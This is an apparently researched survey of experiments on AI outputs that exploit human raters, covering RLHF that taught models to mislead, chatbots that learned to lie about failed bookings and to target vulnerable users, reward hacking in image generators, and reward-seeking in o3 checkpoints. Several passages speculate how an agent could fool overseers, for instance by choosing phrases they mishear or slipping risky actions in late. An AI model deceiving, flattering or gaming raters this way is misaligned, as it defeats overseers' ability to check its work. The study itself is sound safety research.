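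*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* tested clones of individual speakers. People classified only 54% of the recordings correctly, but the study did not find that clones seemed more real than human voices. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* reports that people were more likely to rate AI voices as human in unlabelled recordings of mindfulness exercises, possibly because a calm synthetic voice suits the task. In *AI-generated food stimuli match real counterparts in perceived healthiness and calorie content*, generated pictures matched real ones on those two judgements but not in realism or in how much people wanted to eat the food.

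*Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images* compared real treatment results with AI-enhanced smiles. The enhanced smiles scored 69.2 for attractiveness and the real ones 53.9. Participants could legitimately prefer the enhanced smiles, but 63.2% of them also mistook AI-generated images for real ones. A patient who made this mistake when choosing a treatment might expect a result that no orthodontist had achieved.

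### Pictures that people remember

Memory is easier to check than a first impression, because an experimenter knows which pictures a person has already seen. Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, optimised pictures to be memorable, using an image generator and MemNet, a network that predicts how well people will remember a picture. If z is the list of numbers from which the generator draws a picture, then

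altered picture = generator(z + α × θ)

where θ is a direction that the optimiser learns and α is how far to move along it. The optimiser practised on 400,000 random starting points, adjusting θ so that a move of α would change MemNet's score by α. On new pictures, the score changed by about two thirds of that.

Online participants then played a memory game. They saw a stream of pictures for 0.6 seconds each and pressed a key whenever one reappeared, which happened after 34 to 139 other pictures. The test used 1,500 starting pictures in five versions each, with α from −0.2 to 0.2, and no participant saw two versions of the same picture. Each value of α received 4,740 responses, none of which had been used in the optimisation.

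Recognition improved at every step. The odds of recognising a picture roughly doubled from the lowest setting to the highest, so if people recognised a picture 60% of the time at the lowest, they would recognise it about 76% of the time at the highest. People were equally good at telling the pictures from real photographs at every setting, so the pictures did not become less realistic.

The optimiser typically enlarged and centred the main object, simplified the background and brightened the colours. Enlarging the object alone raised the odds by only about a fifth over the range tested. The most effective picture combined several exaggerated features, like the striped rod that gull chicks pecked.

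The main measure was how often people pressed the key for a repeated picture. This would rise if people correctly recognised more of the altered pictures, but also if those pictures seemed familiar the first time people saw them, which would be an error. Comparing false recognitions across the five settings would separate the two explanations.

Goetschalckx and colleagues also trained versions of their method to make pictures more beautiful or more cheerful. Networks that predict such judgements gave the altered pictures higher scores, but no participants rated the pictures for beauty or mood, so the results don't show that the method changes those impressions. People did play the memory game with the "beautiful" pictures, which were slightly easier to remember.

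*CogBlender* (2026) applies the same idea to text-to-image generators, steering their pictures towards chosen levels of pleasantness, emotional intensity, sense of control and memorability. The emotional task in Li and colleagues' EEG study provides more direct evidence about mood because it used viewers' own ratings.

### Speech that people mishear

Mishearing a word is a clear error, because what the speaker said is a matter of fact. *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech* (Guan and Valiant, 2019) estimates how much ordinary speech can mislead listeners through the McGurk effect, in which lip movements change the sound people hear. For example, someone who is played the sound "baa" while watching a speaker mouth "vaa" may hear "vaa" or "gaa", even if they know about the effect.

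Guan and Valiant left the sound unchanged and replaced only the video. They didn't use an optimiser. Ten people first helped identify which sounds were vulnerable and which lip movements affected them. A speaker then recorded the mismatched videos.

The researchers sampled 200 common words from a collection of novels, 147 of which contained a vulnerable sound. Twenty new participants misheard 24.8% of these with the misleading video and 10.0% with the sound alone. The researchers also chose 32 short sentences from *Little Women* that they expected people to mishear. They showed videos of these sentences to 1,306 people and excluded 112 for ignoring the instructions. People could watch each video only once, and misheard 32.8% of the sentences with the misleading video compared with 13.4% with the original one.

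It is harder to estimate how common such sentences are. Misleading videos raised the error rate by more than 10% for 23 sentences. The paper gives the sample size as both 200 and 300, so the share is either 11.5% or about 8%. This share is a lower bound because the researchers made videos only for the most promising sentences, and it also depends on the speaker and the listeners.

The videos caused errors but did not control which errors listeners made. One listener heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates", and another heard it as "I can't hear saints". An optimiser would need much finer control to make an overseer hear a particular false statement.

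Choosing vulnerable words could make the illusion stronger. Guan and Valiant built a model that predicts from a word's sounds how vulnerable it is to the illusion. For words outside its training data, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.57. The misleading video lowered accuracy by an average of 50 percentage points for the words with the highest predicted vulnerability. An agent that wrote its own spoken reports and controlled the face on the screen could use such a model to pick phrases that its overseer would mishear. Guan and Valiant proposed an automated system but did not build one.

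They also looked for words that sound different to different people. They searched 5,000 words spoken by software for ones resembling a well-known recording that some people hear as "Laurel" and others as "Yanny". After filtering and slowing the 50 closest matches, they tested the five most promising on 15 people. Five people heard one clip as "worlds", four heard "yikes" or something similar, and six heard "nights" or "lights". Simple selection can find ambiguous sounds, at least in a few words. This kind of illusion is easier to detect than the hovering robot hand, because raters who compared answers would disagree about what they had heard.

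### Steering choices without changing what people see

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) optimised a sequence of events instead of a single stimulus. In their first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward or a sad face if it didn't. Before each choice, an artificial adversary decided which squares would give a reward. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game.

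Training the adversary directly on people would have been too slow, so the researchers divided the work into two stages:

1. They trained a neural network, the learner model, on the choices of 484 people who had played without this adversary. Given a player's past choices and rewards, the model predicted the next choice.
2. They stopped changing the learner model and had the adversary play against it many times. Reinforcement learning rewarded the adversary whenever the model chose the target.

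The finished adversary then played against 157 people, who chose the target 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. It often assigned rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, using up its quota without the player noticing. When a player strayed from the target, it assigned rewards to the target more often for a while.

The adversary influenced what people learned by controlling which outcomes they saw, so a player could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the target had more rewards. People saw every smiling and sad face correctly and received every reward they were shown, so this is not perceptual exploitation in the strict sense. It is closer to the example of the AI system that hides error messages from its log, because a record of the unseen outcomes would help players more than better eyesight, which would not help at all.

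Someone who always chose the target in this game would collect 25 rewards, the same number a person choosing at random could expect. The steering therefore did not necessarily leave people worse off, although it worked through a false belief about the squares.

The second game is more like monitoring. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The researchers trained the learner model on data from 770 people, and the adversary could choose only when the rare shapes appeared. It placed more of them towards the end, when people made more mistakes. The 139 people who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary did not see how individual players responded, so it relied entirely on lapses of attention that people have in common. An agent could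 try something similar by submitting a risky action for approval late in a long series of harmless ones.

In a third game, people could invest money with the adversary, which received three times the amount and decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then less, and nothing in the last of the ten rounds. In a test with 209 people, it earned significantly more than a version that repaid random amounts. The same method can also serve a player's interests. Another adversary, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, reduced the gap between them in a test with 155 people.

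The adversary was more successful when it was trained against a model of the learner it would face. In simulations of the first game, an adversary trained against the human learner model got that model to choose the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm. Real people chose the target less often than the simulated 76.4%, at 70%, perhaps because they differed from the players who had supplied the training data.

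Human feedback training has the same two stages and differs mainly in what the model predicts. Dezfouli and colleagues' model tracked how a person's choices changed with experience, whereas a standard reward model scores each output without tracking what the rater has seen before. Training against a standard reward model could therefore produce outputs that look better than they are, but it would not directly reward building up a rater's trust over many outputs to exploit it later.

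## Training experiments with human raters

In experiments with language models and image generators, people judge whether an output is good, and training selects for their approval. This is much closer to human oversight of AI than the game in which an adversary steered people's choices between two squares. However, most of these experiments use text, which limits what they can show about perception.

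### Auditing the false approval rate

An auditor can measure the false approval rate before and after training to find out whether training has made outputs better or only more convincing. This requires a reference judgement for every output and raters who don't see those judgements.

Suppose that raters approve 40 of 100 wrong answers before training and 60 of 100 wrong answers after it. The rate has risen by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of

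√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.07

or 7 points, so the true rise probably lies between 6 and 34 points. Accuracy may not have moved. If each version of the system also gave 100 right answers, and raters approved 80 of them both times, overall approval rose from 60% to 70% while accuracy stayed at 50%. A developer who looked only at approval would think the system had improved.

Raters may approve a larger share of wrong answers after training even if training didn't make those answers more convincing. Raters may have become more lenient, in which case they should also approve more right answers. Or training may have corrected the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones. Suppose that 50 of 100 wrong answers contain obvious mistakes and raters approve 10 of those, while the other 50 contain subtle mistakes and raters approve 30. If training corrects every obvious mistake and changes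 nothing else, the approval rate for wrong answers rises from 40% to 60%, even though raters now approve 30 wrong answers instead of 40. An auditor can avoid this second problem by comparing only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

An auditor needs about 1,500 wrong answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as a rise from 40% to 45%. The image changes in Google's brief-exposure experiment raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points, and an auditor with only 100 wrong answers would usually miss an effect of that size.

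### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an audit of this kind on two tasks. In the first task, a language model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Several people had established the right answers beforehand, with no time limit. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

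The raters were 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students with programming experience for the second. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. The readers could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question, enough to read about 750 words at 250 words a minute, or roughly a fifth of an average passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

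Training used three automatic rewards, and no rater scored outputs during it. For question answering, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and another on users' votes between general chatbot answers. For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward imitated the raters, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than that of true correctness with raters' verdicts (0.49).

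| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Rater error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, model of general chatbot votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three conditions. In the first, raters ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

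The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rises aren't just the result of easy mistakes disappearing. With about 100 such questions per condition, each rise is around three times its standard error. The raters also tried no less hard after training. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the condition, 71% to 90% of raters made more errors after training. The programming result is the least certain because it comes from only ten people.

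The raters' written explanations suggest how the outputs misled them. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory or relied on irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case the trained model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. Other arguments contained selective quotations from real passages or subtle errors about cause and effect.

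The wrong programs became harder to read, with more complicated control flow and fewer separately named parts. They also contained fewer of the crash-prone lines that raters checked first. Raters therefore relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout let the rater find the mistake.

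### Training on true correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the reference judgement, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed all the tests. Raters then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions in each task. Correctness rose, but raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. The false approval rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards.

This comparison keeps the starting model, the training algorithm and the rating procedure the same, so it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't make wrong outputs much more convincing unless the reward is imperfect.

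In the question-answering task, it is less clear which imperfection matters, because the rewards differed both in accuracy and in whether they covered the argument. The imperfect rewards scored the answer and the argument together, but the correctness reward ignored the argument. Training on the correctness reward therefore gave the model no incentive to make its arguments more persuasive, and raters often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. A third run, with a reward model that checked each argument against the whole passage, would separate the effects of the two differences. The programming task is easier to interpret because both rewards scored only the program's test results.

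### The dispute over the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model being trained had seen only the first 482 tokens, or word fragments, of passages averaging about 5,000. Another language model they used to check the shortened passages classified 86–88% as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models hadn't seen any part of the passages. Training could therefore make arguments sound better but do little to make answers more accurate.

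They then repeated one of the three conditions, question answering with the general reward model. They supplied whole passages, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, and the older model or its instructions may explain why accuracy originally fell as the reward rose.

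Chandna and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where the training software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. They did not rerun this condition.

According to their post, the original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that real evaluators also have limited information, and that the human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper never mentioned the shortened passages.

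The critics are right that the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people, because a developer would normally let a model read the text it is asked about. But the raters had the whole passage and still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. This is good evidence that optimising against a reward that can't detect an error can produce outputs that hide the error from people too. If all raters shared a perceptual blind spot, a reward model trained on their ratings would similarly be unable to detect the errors they missed.

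The critics also didn't show their own model's answers to raters. At 72% accuracy, 28% of answers are wrong, and those could be either more or less convincing than before. Nobody has measured the false approval rate under the corrected set-up.

### Confident wording that hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the style of answers through prompts rather than training. They told language models to respond cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the people who judged the answers. Some crowdworkers marked errors, others rated overall quality, and a third group rated how assertive each answer was. The researchers checked a sample themselves as a reference.

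| Style requested | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No particular style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures leave out answers in which the model refused the request. Crowdworkers reported factual errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but only about a tenth as often in assertive ones. The researchers checked around 60 answers per style, so each of their percentages has a standard error of about 5 points. That is too imprecise to show that assertive answers contained more errors, but the difference between the crowdworkers and the researchers is far too large to be chance. The researchers knew what the experiment was about and acknowledge that their judgements may not be strictly unbiased.

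Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The crowdworkers could have made up for missing knowledge this way, but an assertive tone may have made checking seem unnecessary. They also seemed to rate answers by a general impression. When the study included answers to a different question as an attention check, crowdworkers marked them down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, although an irrelevant answer can be true.

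Difficult language had much less effect than confidence. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple words and 4.4% of those in technical language. This suggests that they missed most of the factual errors because of tone rather than reading effort.

Repetition differs because raters can notice a repeated phrase without outside knowledge. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of the technical answers and 10.5% of the assertive ones, while crowdworkers reported it in 3.2% and 1.2%. The researchers' figures come from fewer than ten answers in each style, and the two groups may have disagreed about what counts as repetition. Still, of the effects in the study, this one looks most like crowdworkers failing to notice something on the page.

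The experiment used human raters but did not train a model. It is relevant to training because people's ratings of an answer's quality had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answer sounded. A reward model trained on such ratings would probably favour assertive answers, whether or not they were correct. Llama 2, which was trained on human feedback, did sound more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

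### Simulated users with known weaknesses

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model over several rounds to win approval from another model, which played the user and gave feedback. Using real users would have been expensive, and some of the situations, such as drug use, would have raised ethical problems.

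In one situation, a simulated user asked a chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Simulated users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often said that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another situation, users who wanted to do something harmful gave good feedback when the chatbot encouraged them, and it learned to do so.

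Through training, chatbots could also learn to target a small minority of users. When only 2% of users in the therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with almost everyone else. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would encounter two of these users on average, and none about 13% of the time. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

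Williams and colleagues had mixed results when they used a language model to filter out training conversations that it judged harmful. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot then steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. Training still rewarded the chatbot for misleading users, but in a different way.

The researchers wrote the weakness into the simulation, so these experiments show how readily training finds an existing weakness, but not whether people have it. Targeting individuals is also harder with paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the person who will score its output. Training can then exploit only the errors that many raters share, which probably include perceptual errors.

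### What overoptimised image generators produce

Image generators are a natural place to look for evidence that training exploits human vision. Researchers have recorded a consistent set of defects in generators optimised heavily against models of human preference. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that images from two training methods converged on the same saturated style, backgrounds and sunlight. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that several other methods produced overly detailed images with fine-grained noise.

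Hong and colleagues' image generators produced garish colours and duplicated limbs, and the defects varied with the reward. A reward for human preference led to bright, striking pictures, while a reward for detecting the requested objects led to plain, centred ones. Distorted shapes appeared under every reward they tried. With the preference reward, the quality measures began to collapse shortly after 1,200 training steps.

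In Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of sound and flawed images, two common automatic measures of image quality scored the flawed image higher in most pairs, one in 118 and the other in 122. A checker that the researchers tuned on about 200 labelled images did so in only 39. Adding the checker to training with the preference reward raised the realism score on one benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55, so some of the earlier aesthetic gain had apparently come from making images less realistic.

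Ban and colleagues saw similar problems with the reward model they built from votes. When they optimised against that model alone, its scores kept rising while the images stopped improving and then got worse. Unrequested scraps of garbled text appeared, and pictures drifted towards photorealism even when the user had requested a cartoon. They then added detectors for these defects. An image with a detected defect lost any bonus for human preference, but an image without defects earned nothing extra, so the generator had no incentive to optimise for the detectors.

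With these and other safeguards in place, one trained generator scored 69 Elo points higher than its starting version in blind votes by users, so people would prefer its images in about 60% of comparisons. The higher rating came from real people, but they voted on the same website that supplied the training votes, so a perceptual error shared by its users could have gone unnoticed both times.

Some recent human evaluations are much smaller. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), the only human judge was one of its authors. The procedure asked for separate verdicts on whether the text in an image was accurate and whether the image looked good, which helps show when attractiveness hides a mistake. But with only one judge, we can't tell a personal preference from an error most people would make.

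These defects are mainly cases of reward hacking, since people identified the duplicated limbs and garbled text. But researchers looking for defects may be more careful than ordinary raters. Researchers could test this with Hong and colleagues' pairs by showing each pair to some people for a second and letting others enlarge it and take as long as they like. Training on quick votes could exploit the defects that only the second group notices.

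### Models that adapt to what the grader wants

Selection alone could explain all of these results, whereas an agent that deliberately searched for raters' weaknesses would need to take the judge into account. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training makes models more likely to take the judge into account in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define a grader as the automated process that scores a model's outputs, and call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

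Observing a model's behaviour is usually not enough to tell whether it aims to please the grader or to do what its developers intend, because both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded completing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other's stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

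The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run for capabilities that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the grader supposedly rewarded multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the earlier version and about 68 in the later one. Across 14 programming evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader on neutral style choices, such as the type of quotation marks, also rose during training. Preferences between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

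The method has to reverse both parties' preferences because, in preliminary experiments that described only one authority, models inferred that other authorities wanted the same thing, so the results did not show whom they were trying to please. The researchers checked the reversed version on models they had trained to please the grader, users or the company's leadership, and it identified the right party each time. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, a version trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

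The experiment shows that training can strengthen a model's tendency to act on what its judge rewards, which a model would need to search deliberately for human raters' weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues argue that, with a flawed grader, a model with this tendency would pursue what looks correct over what is correct. But the grader in the experiment was software, and the documents told the models what it rewarded, so they did not have to discover a weakness or predict what a person would miss. The results also apply only to the programming tasks tested and to versions of o3 without safety training.

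The same method could test the missing step, which is whether a model adapts to the limits of human vision. One copy of a model could train on documents saying that overseers inspect full-size screenshots, and another copy on documents saying that they see only thumbnails. If the second copy more often submitted pages whose defects disappear at thumbnail size, it would be adapting in this way.

### Whether any experiment has isolated a perceptual error

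Each effect depends mainly on a different kind of mistake, and only some of the experiments involved real people.

| Effect | Main source of the mistake | Who judged the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or selective evidence (Wen and colleagues) | Persuasion, helped by too little time to read | Real raters |
| Wrong programs that are hard to read (Wen and colleagues) | Reading effort and incomplete tests | Real raters |
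| Factual errors in assertive answers (Hosking and colleagues) | Persuasion and missing knowledge | Real raters, no training |
| Overlooked repetition (Hosking and colleagues) | Probably reading effort | Real raters, no training |
| False reports of a booking (Williams and colleagues) | Missing knowledge | Simulated users |
| Encouragement of harmful plans (Williams and colleagues) | Persuasion through flattery | Simulated users |
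| Distorted images (Hong and colleagues) | The reward model's error, which people could see | Real people labelled the test pairs |
| Broken promises (Højmark and colleagues) | No human mistake | Automated grader, described in documents |

No experiment in the table has isolated a perceptual error. The readers could see all of the invented statistics, and the programmers all of the code. Dense code comes closest, since its layout affects how easily a person spots a mistake, but understanding a program also takes reasoning. Showing new raters the same wrong programs in a clearer layout would measure how much the layout contributed. The simulated robot hand is still the clearest case of training that produced a visual mistake, but its developers didn't measure how often raters made it.

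An experiment with images could better isolate the role of perception. Researchers would train two copies of an image generator, the first on votes from people who saw each pair of images for one second, and the second on votes from people who could enlarge the images and had no time limit. New raters would then judge flawed images from both copies, first at a glance and then at full size. If the first copy's images won more approval at a glance but lost that advantage at full size, training would have exploited what people failed to see, because the raters' knowledge and tastes would be the same both times.

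## Observations of deployed AI systems

People judge released AI systems far more often than they judge systems in experiments. The best-known public site for comparing chatbots had collected 9.2 million votes on text answers by 22 November 2026, according to Arena (2026). But a vote records only which answer a person chose. A vote for the longer of two answers could come from someone who wanted the detail or from someone who overlooked a mistake in its fourth paragraph.

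Researchers can distinguish raters' preferences from their errors when they control the outputs. In *Style Over Substance*, for example, Wu and Aji had people judge deliberately flawed answers. Researchers don't have this control in ordinary use, so they can see which outputs people approve of but can seldom tell why.

### Length and formatting at LMArena

Arena is a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the user votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site then reveals the models' names, and only votes cast before the reveal count. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to estimate each AI model's strength, then ranks the AI models by strength.

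In August 2024 the site's operators added a correction for style, which they describe in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They extended the formula to

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + c × style difference

with a separate c for each of four features: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each difference is relative, calculated as (A − B) / (A + B). Answers of 520 and 500 tokens therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. Fitting the formula estimates the strengths and the effects of style together, and the corrected ranking uses only the strengths.

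Length had by far the largest effect on votes, with a coefficient of 0.249. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. LMSYS normalised the differences between answers before fitting. If this means measuring them in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer longer by one standard deviation wins 56% of votes against an equally strong rival. Faint image changes biased people's judgements of which picture looked more like a cat by about the same amount.

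On the site's scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, a steady advantage of this size is worth about 43 points. That is more than the 34 points that separated the first model from the fifteenth in November 2026.

The correction moved some models a long way in the 2024 ranking. Models can share a rank.

| Model | Uncorrected rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
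|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting correction than from the length correction, although length had the larger coefficient. A model's rank depends on how much its style differs from its rivals' as well as on how much voters care about that difference. Without length in the formula, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111 because formatting acts as a proxy for length.

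### What the correction can't separate

The formula gives every model its own strength, so it estimates the effect of length mainly by comparing the same models on different requests. If a model wins more often when its answers are unusually long, the formula attributes the extra wins to length, even though those answers may be longer because they contain more useful content. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of a worked explanation for a reasoning question, which makes an answer both longer and better. The correction can therefore remove the effect of real quality along with that of superficial appeal.

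Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found a similar pattern on a separate platform, where users compare answers during their own conversations. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of comparisons, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Most of these users had a college degree, so the pattern is not limited to less educated people.

Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users subconsciously associate a longer wait with more careful work, but warns that other differences between the models could explain the result. This effect would be easier to test than the effect of length, because a platform could delay randomly chosen answers by a few seconds without changing their text. Any extra votes for the delayed answers would then be due to the wait.

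Tone has a smaller effect once the formula accounts for length. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an AI model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of contests, but this figure also reflects differences between the models that wrote the answers. In the full formula, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.029, about an eighth of the coefficient for length, and the number of emoji had almost no effect.

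Very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. The site's example of a very negative answer bluntly dismisses a nonsensical question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge, so some very negative answers may have won because they were right.

Style only partly predicts votes. Liu (2026) analysed about 98,000 votes using style features alone. Given one contest that the left-hand answer won and one that it lost, the resulting model would identify the win 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time, so voters had not obviously learned to discount long answers.

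### How the site handles style now

The style-corrected ranking of text models was the default view in late October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Arena doesn't apply the correction to every ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search tool ranking went back to the uncorrected formula in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

Arena's public dataset of past rankings includes versions with and without style correction for text, vision (text answers to questions about pictures), search and documents. It has only one version for image generation, image editing, video and web development. Arena therefore has no published style correction for the outputs that people judge mainly by eye.

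In May 2026 the site found a clearer sign of error in its votes. It had begun to interrupt some ordinary chats with a comparison between two models, and users favoured the answer on the left. If the site assigns sides at random, an answer's side is unrelated to its quality. The site now estimates and removes this bias in the same way as the effect of style. But training could not have exploited the bias, because a model can't choose the side on which its answer appears.

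The site also added a reference judgement in July 2026. According to Arena, software extracts checkable claims from both answers, AI agents search the web to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and the answer with the higher average wins. Users can choose a ranking that weights these results at 25% and human votes at 75%.

The agents have checked over 2 million claims and judged 87% of those in ordinary text conversations to be true. Answers in those conversations contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

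Scores for factual accuracy and human preference were only weakly related, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as accuracy got more weight. This alone doesn't show that those models exploited voters, because when two scores are weakly related, the top models on one will usually be less exceptional on the other. The comparison also doesn't show why voters missed false claims. Lack of knowledge is a likelier cause than faulty perception, since few people can check a statement about conformal prediction or a programming library by looking at it more closely.

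Another recent change could spread voters' errors more widely. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) reports that since 30 July the site has also offered rankings produced by reward models that it built from millions of users' preferences.

### The experimental version of Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released the Llama 4 family of models. Its announcement gave one of them, Maverick, a score of 1,417 on LMArena, enough for second place. That score came from an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model people could download.

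A few days later, the site said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, changed its rules for submissions and promised to add the downloadable version. TechCrunch reported that this version entered the ranking in 32nd place.

Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants. A spokesperson described the submitted model as a version optimised for chat that also performed well on LMArena. Meta had labelled the model experimental, so the dispute was about whether that label was sufficient disclosure. Meta's head of generative AI separately denied a rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions.

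The experimental version wrote long, cheerful answers with many emoji. When LMArena corrected for tone and emoji as well as length and formatting, this version and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. This suggests that style earned the model some of its votes. But voters could see the emoji and the enthusiasm, and many may have just enjoyed them. Researchers could use the published contests to check how often voters chose a wrong answer over a right one, which the ranking alone doesn't show.

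The case also prompted questions about how companies select models before release. Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names, and publishes a score only for a model that the company later releases. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper critical of Arena that Willison (2025) discusses in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Arena disputed some of the paper's other figures. For example, it put the share of open models on the site at 40.9%, not the paper's 8.8%.

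As in the earlier selection example, choosing the best-rated variant inflates its score. If 27 variants were equally good and chance moved their measured scores by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would score about 20 points too high on average. Since September 2025, the site has marked scores as preliminary for models it tested anonymously, until enough new votes arrive. New votes remove the inflation caused by chance, but not the effect of errors that most voters share.

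### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

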